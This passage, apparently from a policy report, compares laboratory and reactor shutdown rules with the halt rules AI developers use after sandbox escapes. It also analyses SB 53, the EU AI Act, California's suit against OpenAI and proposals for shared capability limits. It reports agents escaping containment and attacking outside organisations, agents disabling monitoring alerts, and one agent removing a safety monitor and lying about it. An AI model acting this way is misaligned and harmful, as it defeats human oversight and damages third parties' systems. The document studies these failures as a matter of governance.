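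The CDC's influenza laboratory had also sent a dangerous bird flu virus to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. On 11 July the CDC announced that it had closed the influenza laboratory, which would not reopen "until adequate procedures are put in place", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CDC Director Closes Flu Laboratory* (2014). The CDC also stopped all transfers of biological material out of its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, including those within the agency. MPR News' *CDC safety lapses shut 2 labs, stop shipments* (2014) reports that the order covered the agency's laboratories in Atlanta and Fort Collins, Colorado.

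The CDC widened its halt as the evidence grew. It closed one laboratory after the first accident. Once two unrelated laboratories had let something out, the agency had reason to think the fault lay in how it handled transfers generally, and it stopped transfers everywhere. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, as published, has no equivalent step for widening a halt.

The halt was still limited. AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014) reports that disease surveillance and diagnostic reference testing continued. A total stop would have left doctors and vets without a service they needed to detect outbreaks, so the exemption protected the public as well as the agency.

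The CDC said in August that each laboratory had to pass a review of its policies and procedures before restarting transfers. A working group that reported to the CDC's director approved the transfers laboratory by laboratory, and the director put one official, Michael Bell, in charge of laboratory safety, according to Healio (2014). This was more orderly than OpenAI's restart in October 2026, which OpenAI announced three weeks afterwards. Like OpenAI, the CDC judged its own readiness, but outside reviewers and Department of Agriculture inspectors also examined its work.

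That same summer, government staff found six forgotten vials of smallpox at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), two of which held live virus. A later CDC report recounts that the government then urged every federal agency that kept infectious agents to hold a "Safety Stand-Down" and immediately sweep its facilities. AI developers have no such arrangement. Anthropic seems to have checked its own tests because OpenAI disclosed a breach, but nobody asked the rest of the industry to do the same.

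### The gain-of-function funding pause

In October 2014 the White House went further and paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study them, even though these experiments had not caused any of the accidents. The pause covered projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. The government asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Work on naturally occurring strains could continue unless it was likely to make them more dangerous.

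The head of the funding agency could grant an exception if a project was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. NIH used this power to let some projects resume, including work on MERS.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a process in which government experts review proposals to create especially dangerous viruses before the department funds them. The condition for restarting was a system for judging the experiments, and nobody had shown that the experiments themselves had become safer. This condition resembles OpenAI's duty to halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

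Some virologists thought the pause was too broad. To test a treatment for MERS, researchers may need a version of the virus that makes mice ill, and adapting the virus to mice could fall under the definition. Others thought the pause was too weak because it bound only federal money and covered only three kinds of virus, so a privately funded laboratory could carry on. Both complaints seem right. The White House had defined the halt by what an experiment might produce, which people can dispute in almost every case, while the CDC had defined its closures by place. A halt to every test that used a particular sandbox is much easier to enforce than a halt to "frontier training", which has the same problem as the funding pause.

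### Where the comparisons hold and where they break

AI developers have borrowed from both industries. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, and Amodei has compared a waiting period between models to a control rod, which slows a reactor's chain reaction. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as nuclear ones.

The comparison is strongest on what should count as a trigger. A reactor operator must act when the containment might not work, even if nothing has leaked, and the CDC closed a laboratory over samples that might have been harmless. Neither had to show that a danger threshold had been crossed or that anyone meant harm. A technician's mistake counted as much as a design fault, so by this standard the connections that Irregular left open would have been enough to halt the tests.

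But a reactor's containment is a backup. It can fail for an hour without a release, because the fuel's casing and the cooling system still hold the radioactive material. In July and September the models had already got out, which is more like a release of radiation than a faulty air lock. Finding a hole in a sandbox before a model has used it would be closer to the reactor trigger.

For the same reason, nobody should copy the reactor's time limits. OpenAI stopped its September run within three hours of the escape, well within the seven hours a reactor operator has to reach hot standby, but the agent had already sent all its questions by then. Allowing an hour for repairs is safe when an accident is very unlikely to happen in that hour, but much less safe when thousands of agents are looking for a way past the controls at the same time.

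The deepest difference is that engineers know what a containment building has to withstand. The federal rules on leak testing, which CustomsMobile reproduces, define a calculated peak pressure for the accident that the building must survive. Engineers can build to that figure and test against it, and steam doesn't get stronger from year to year. A model's ability to defeat its containment tends to rise with each generation, and developers measure it poorly, as OpenAI did with the July model. Unlike steam, a model can also search for weaknesses in its containment and leave notes telling other models where to find them.

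A leak test on a building stays informative for years, but a sandbox test is out of date once the developer has a more capable model. A rule based on the one for reactors would have to make each test valid only for the model it covered. Even then, the developer would still be testing the sandbox against attackers it already has, when the sandbox needs to contain a model it hasn't finished training.

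Germs are a somewhat better comparison, since an escaped germ can multiply, as a model might by copying itself. But scientists usually know enough about a germ to choose a biosafety level before they handle it, while a developer has to run a new model to find out how dangerous it is. The July escape happened during such a test. In this respect, training a frontier model is more like gain-of-function research than diagnostic work, because the researchers are making something whose abilities they can't fully predict.

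The two industries also face less competitive pressure than AI developers when they stop. The CDC had no rival about to overtake it while its laboratories were shut. A utility loses revenue during a shutdown, but it doesn't fall behind in a technological race, and other American plants have similar conditions in their licences.

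## What existing law requires after a containment failure

The main laws on frontier AI, in California and the European Union, require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report certain incidents, but leave most decisions about stopping to the developer. They have no equivalent of the rule in nuclear reactor licences that requires operators to repair failed containment within an hour or begin shutting down. When California went to court in November 2026 over escapes by OpenAI's models, it relied on much older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

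### What counts as an incident in California

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later RL, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

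- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

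The list does not include an escape that hurts nobody. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but only where a single incident risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The July breach was far below that threshold.

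So OpenAI probably had to report the breach only if it fitted the last item, on deception. The agents escaped by exploiting software flaws, which defeats a control without obviously deceiving the company that installed it. A prosecutor could argue that an agent using someone else's credentials is impersonating that person. The exemption for tests wouldn't help OpenAI much, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the prosecutor would still have to show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Act provides no method for doing so.

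A later discovery fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did so deceptively and this increased catastrophic risk, California's reporting duty would apply even though nobody was hurt.

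A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a developer that finds an incident late because it monitors its models poorly also has a later deadline.

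The public will learn little from these reports. The full reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from the state's public records law. Each year the Office must publish a report containing only anonymised and aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the July breach under SB 53.

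The reporting section does not require a developer to stop work while it investigates. The Office can review a report, and either the Office or the attorney general can send it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The section does not give the Office or the attorney general power to order a halt.

### How a company's own promise becomes a duty

SB 53 could still require a halt indirectly. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Suppose a framework says that the developer will stop an RL run whenever a model reaches the internet from a closed environment. If a model gets out and the developer continues the run, the developer has broken the law, even if the model did no damage. CalMatters (2025) puts the maximum fine for violating a framework at $1 million per violation.

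If the framework says only that the developer "would strongly consider pausing", as Anthropic's does for most situations, carrying on after the same escape would be lawful. A developer that writes a precise halt clause takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids, so a cautious lawyer would advise vague wording.

The Act limits this a little by requiring a framework to describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, and the enacted version still lets each developer choose its own.

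OpenAI's halt clause may not be binding under SB 53. The clause is in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI names a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under the Act. The highest hacking tier in that document repeats the two tests for Critical almost word for word, but without a duty to halt. OpenAI writes there that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards, and that it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable. It doesn't write that unacceptable risk should stop development, though a reader could infer that.

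California could argue that the Preparedness Framework counts as well. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. Both documents fit that definition, and OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices. OpenAI could answer that it keeps the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law, and that a company should be free to promise more than the law requires without making the additional promises legally binding. That answer has some merit as policy, since companies would otherwise promise less.

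Whichever document counts, a separate provision bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A company that published a halt clause it never meant to follow could violate this provision, although the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient clause in its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. If Anthropic's 2023 promise had still been in force this year, SB 53 would have given it legal weight for less than two months before the company withdrew it.

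Even a clear violation might cost a company less than complying. In the earlier illustration, a narrow two-week halt cost $100 million. At $1 million per violation, California would have to count 100 violations before the fines matched that cost. Damage to the company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent than the fines.

### The stronger bills that came before

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and shutting down every copy under the developer's control. The developer's safety protocol would also have had to describe when it would carry out a full shutdown.

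SB 1047's definition of a safety incident was closer to a containment failure. It included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls, if either increased the risk of severe harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for violations that harmed people or property or threatened public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million if that cost was $500 million.

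Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it targeted models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He then convened a working group whose report led to SB 53. Another analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have been useful in September 2026, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI built a central kill switch afterwards, and the bill would have required something like it before training began. But the bill let developers write their own conditions for shutting a model down, so a developer that wrote vague ones would have had much the same freedom to continue as it has under SB 53.

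New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar history. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its definition of an incident resembled the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed the bar on deployment but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

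### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents "without undue delay". Companies may sign an accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

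The Code also contains the nearest thing in these laws to a duty to stop. Signatories agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. However, signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable, so, as in California, they benefit from keeping them vague. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

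Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, enough to cover the cost of several narrow halts. The Commission has the clearest power of any authority to order a halt, but its power to restrict and recall applies to models on the market, with no mention of training.

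The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The research model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release, so OpenAI could say that the exclusion covered it. The Commission could reply that the attack on Hugging Face's servers made this a test in real-world conditions, though that argument would be awkward because nobody planned that part of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same tests, was already on sale.

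### How fast a developer must report

Reporting deadlines matter to the case for halting because a report brings in someone who might ask why the work is still running. OpenAI's staff had an alert about the ExploitGym agents on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The table shows when each deadline would have expired if it had run from the alert and the event had qualified. Under most of these rules, the event probably would not have qualified.

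| Rule | Deadline | Expiry if counted from 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 28 June |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and RAISE Act | 72 hours | 30 June |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 July |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 12 July |

If the June alert counts as discovery, every deadline except California's ordinary one would have expired before the attack. But if discovery means the day OpenAI realised its agents were attacking Hugging Face, the deadlines ran from 20 July, and the company announced the breach the next day. A shorter deadline would have helped only if the law had also required OpenAI to report the June alert, before anyone knew what it would lead to.

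### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He had announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds and does not cite SB 53. One ground is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a public official ask a court to end something that endangers many people at once.

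Neither ground depends on what OpenAI wrote in its framework or on whether anyone died. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it moved forward "even in the face of evidence that its cybersecurity safeguards were insufficient". In effect, he is alleging that OpenAI should have stopped. If a court agreed, continuing after a known containment failure could be unlawful even for a developer with no halt clause, so developers would gain much less from having a vague clause. The drawback is that developers can learn little in advance from a general standard about when they must stop.

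In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the July attack the company admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, which helps his case. Whether the claim succeeds will depend on exactly what OpenAI had promised and to whom.

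According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But the losses of control were not necessarily all attacks, and nobody can calculate an escape rate without knowing the number of tests. Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

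Some of the other incidents the complaint alleges are serious, including unauthorised access to, and attacks on, databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". Inc. Russia lists the software package distributor RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government sites among the organisations involved. It adds that, according to the attorney general, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, most of them not previously public, and that some exposed employees' personal data. Access to health records might breach privacy law, but SB 53 would require a report to the state only if the access led to death, injury or a catastrophe, or involved the model deceiving its developer.

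OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories had found. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. Other developers' models did break into other organisations, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. Pusateri's complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it is a weak defence of OpenAI's safeguards, because the July attack was easier to foresee if every laboratory knew that its models might get out.

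A better defence against the nuisance claim is that OpenAI has since fixed the problem. But its repairs after July did not prevent the September escape, and the court may want independent evidence that the later repairs work.

The Associated Press reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models and to give up profits from practices the state calls risky. NPR writes that California also seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and equitable relief. The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. One violation for each of 80 incidents would total at most $200,000, although a court might count a violation for every person affected. An order changing development and testing would likely matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

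California may have another way to enforce safety promises. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with Bonta in 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the July breach.

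A lawsuit is too slow to trigger a halt. Bonta filed his 128 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and by then OpenAI had stopped and restarted work twice. But a judge could still forbid certain tests until an independent party had checked the containment. OpenAI would then have to meet a restart condition it had not written.

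## Proposals for limits shared by all developers

If California's suit succeeds, it will bind only OpenAI. A developer that stops puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on, which is the main reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing its promise to pause. Several proposals would hold every developer to the same limit.

### What a company loses by halting alone

Suppose two equally matched companies learn that their containment is unreliable, and each must decide whether to halt. The figures in this example are invented. Every company that continues adds $2 billion to each company's expected losses, through lawsuits, lost trust and harsher rules after an accident. If only one halts, it loses another $3 billion by falling behind, and its rival gains $3 billion.

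| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −$5 billion, B: +$1 billion |
| **A continues** | A: +$1 billion, B: −$5 billion | A: −$4 billion, B: −$4 billion |

A is $1 billion better off if it continues, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both continue and lose $4 billion each, although neither would have lost anything if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

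A penalty for continuing changes the result if the expected penalty is more than $1 billion. A $2 billion fine is enough if the chance of getting caught is above 50%, and a $10 billion fine is enough if that chance is above 10%. California's maximum fine for a single violation would be far too small.

Verification can work without a fine if each company promises to halt only while the other does. Suppose company A secretly continues, and company B resumes as soon as it finds out. If gains and losses build up evenly over the planned halt, A comes out ahead only if its work stays hidden for more than 80% of that time.

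Companies need an agreement mainly for long or wide halts, since the dilemma doesn't arise when a halt costs little. If the lost lead were worth $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion, each company would halt whatever the other did, because halting would save it $2 billion in expected losses. This is consistent with events in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work for a few weeks without waiting for anyone else.

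### Coordinated pausing and the staff letter

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing in 2023. If a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, run by its developer or an outside evaluator, the developer stops certain work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop related work. They resume once they have studied the capability, added safeguards and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be based on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law.

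The duty to notify is the most useful part for containment failures. Under such a duty, the first of Irregular's clients to notice a breach would have had to warn the others, provided escapes triggered the duty as well as capabilities. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common incident-reporting protocols on 21 September, the day after an OpenAI agent reached a chatbot.

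The staff letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for government help in developing tools to pace AI, but it did not propose a trigger for stopping or say who should stop what. Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 OpenAI employees among its more than 1,000 signatories in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want a shared limit.

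A week later the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published its own ideas for such a limit in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. This limit would let a developer whose sandbox failed continue its work if its models were below that level.

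### Amodei's proposed law

In September, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because nobody could check the other promises without them.

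Amodei's November essay proposes principles for legislation, three of which would let or require someone to stop work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News give the details.

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | When work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A developer finishes training a much more capable model | The law sets the period, and an agency can extend it | Using the model to improve its successors, except for safety work | After 60 to 90 days, or later if the agency extends the wait |
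| Testing and auditing | Tests find an unacceptable risk to the public | The authorities, using tests by government or licensed testers | Release, training or internal use | Not specified |
| Capability thresholds | A model passes a threshold without matching safety and security | A qualified agency | Training or deployment | When the model meets the required standard |

The testing power comes closest to a halt after a containment failure. The mandatory tests would cover loss of control, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents. An agency could therefore treat an escape as evidence of unacceptable risk, though it wouldn't have to. Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds, so developers can't yet tell which models the thresholds would cover.

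An agency would also be too slow to order the first halt. OpenAI's September agent had sent all its questions before anyone at the company stopped the run, and an official following a legal procedure would take longer. The law would work better if it required the developer to stop at once and let the agency decide when work could restart. The agency's review would provide the outside check missing from OpenAI's restart in October.

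The waiting period, like Anthropic's own 14-day version, would not stop the kind of work in which the July and September escapes happened.

### Limits measured in perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. He suggested using this and other measurements to set common numerical limits that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone towards this might be a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

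The measure is called perplexity, and *Perplexity of a probability distribution* gives the formula, which multiplies together the inverses of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens and takes the *n*th root for *n* tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. If a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the inverses are 2, 4, 2 and 4. Their product is 64, and its fourth root is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

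OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.04 in this example and 0 for a perfect predictor. The log-perplexities in the table come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexities were calculated on the assumption that these are natural logarithms, as is usual in the field.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
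| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Models that Pachocki expects | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The unnamed model is 0.06 from the top of the range where Pachocki expects the next surprises, a smaller gap than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He did not propose that range as the first limit, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set neither a first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't define the milestone or specify who would verify it. The proposal outlines a trigger and a restart condition but leaves out most of the details.

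Perplexity has an advantage as a trigger because a developer can watch it fall during pretraining and stop at the limit before giving the model any tools. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually come later, and in July such a test led to the escape. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, whereas a cap on computing power would let models improve as developers used each chip more efficiently. A METR staff member known online as Tenobrus makes this point in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing.

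#### Comparing one company's score with another's

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when the models predict equally well. Suppose two models each make prediction errors totaling 100, in log-perplexity units, on the same page. Dividing by 100 tokens gives one model a score of 1.00, while dividing by 130 gives the other 0.77 and makes it seem far more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

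Developers can easily solve this problem by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens and using the same text. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so outsiders can't reproduce them. If the text were public, models could train on it and score better without being more capable. An independent body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test itself.

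Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki acknowledging further weaknesses. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability. If the floor were 0.60, for example, going from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, but going from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two-fifths. Limits spaced evenly along the scale would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

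#### Why perplexity can miss a containment failure

Perplexity describes the pretrained model. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Later reinforcement learning can change what a model tries to do. OpenAI had trained July's research model to be persistent, which probably contributed to its escape. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, writes that the measure "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a credential for using another program).

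Perplexity also does not depend on the sandbox. The open connection in Irregular's tests and the network gap in September would have been just as dangerous whatever the models' perplexity. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. That failure would not have moved Astra closer to a perplexity limit, so the limit would not have required OpenAI to respond.

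Pachocki suggests using perplexity to pace general ability, and it may be useful for that. A perplexity limit would also give companies a kind of deadline for better monitoring. But a developer below the limit could keep training in a sandbox it knew was broken, so a shared limit of this kind would need a separate rule for escapes.

### Altman and Brockman's limit on superintelligence

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on it in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, because people might lose control even of a fully aligned system if it did things far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve.

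A developer whose model approached an agreed capability threshold would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. Developers would use perplexity together with other tests to measure how close a model was to a threshold. Anews reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer could reliably monitor its models.

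OpenAI does not specify how to enforce the limits or what part governments would play. It cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. The payoff table shows the same disadvantage for a company that halts alone. But without a penalty or a way to check on rivals, each developer would still have the same reason to continue. Altman and Brockman asked other leading developers to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. A company could sincerely agree to that and still disagree with others about which training run would break the promise.

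### The White House accord and the evaluators

On 12 September Altman hinted that AI companies might soon agree on a coordinated safety plan, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). The closest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

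The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court, so the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment, but external auditors could make cheating easier to detect. In a Scientific American article about an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause, a sceptic said that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk's company has now signed the accord, but this doesn't oblige it to slow down.

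OpenAI has since given outside evaluators much more access than outsiders usually get. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which all study AI systems. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to some of OpenAI's researchers.

These engagements fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. They are temporary, and the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and can't publish its findings about models that only OpenAI's staff use. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it had also asked to investigate internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach.

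None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR might notice if the run it was studying continued during an agreed halt, but it might not know about other runs. To verify a halt, an evaluator would need a list of OpenAI's computing clusters and a record of what each was doing.

Apollo's terms show how difficult independence is in practice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They regard the November arrangement as a retreat from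 Altman's promise.

When a company picks its evaluators and negotiates what they may examine, evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. They also have reputations to protect, though, and few other people have the necessary skills. METR's work on the July breach was plainly useful. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator. An AI agency could likewise assign the evaluators and set their terms, with a levy on developers to fund them.

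### Capture, competition law and China

David Sacks's charge that the companies want protection from competition applies more directly to a law than to a voluntary halt. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argues in an article by Freedom Bunker that large companies that can afford many lawyers would write the rules and shut newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

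Amodei's law would apply only to companies at the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. That doesn't help a start-up trying to reach the frontier, since audits and risk assessments burden small companies more than large ones. The waiting period and the perplexity limits would mostly slow the leaders, because a company catching up with existing models would face these restrictions later, if at all. Sacks and Le Pogam therefore have a better case against the audits and risk assessments than against the limits on progress.

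Le Pogam's worry about officials is a reason to give them a narrow question to decide. Deciding whether a model poses "unacceptable risk" leaves an official far more room for favouritism than deciding whether a model reached the internet from a closed training run.

Antitrust law is an obstacle if the companies act by themselves. In the United States, it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement not to train models beyond a certain level could look like such a restriction. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Congress could remove most of the difficulty by imposing the limit itself. Until then, the companies take less legal risk by sharing incident reports and testing methods than by agreeing on the pace of development.

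The argument about China depends on how long a halt lasts. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A two-week halt would use up at most about 8% of a six-month lead, but a year-long halt would eliminate it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. He wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious. Under his plan, if China refused a deal, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

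Lifland and colleagues also argue that limits in the United States would slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less to steal. If a third of Chinese progress came from such copying and stopped during a six-month American halt, the United States would still lose four months of its lead. That is a large loss, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the true share.

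The United States and China have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomes. A country that reported an escape wouldn't have to halt anything, but the other country would at least know to check its own systems.

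## What the cases share, and whether such triggers are too vague or too easily ignored

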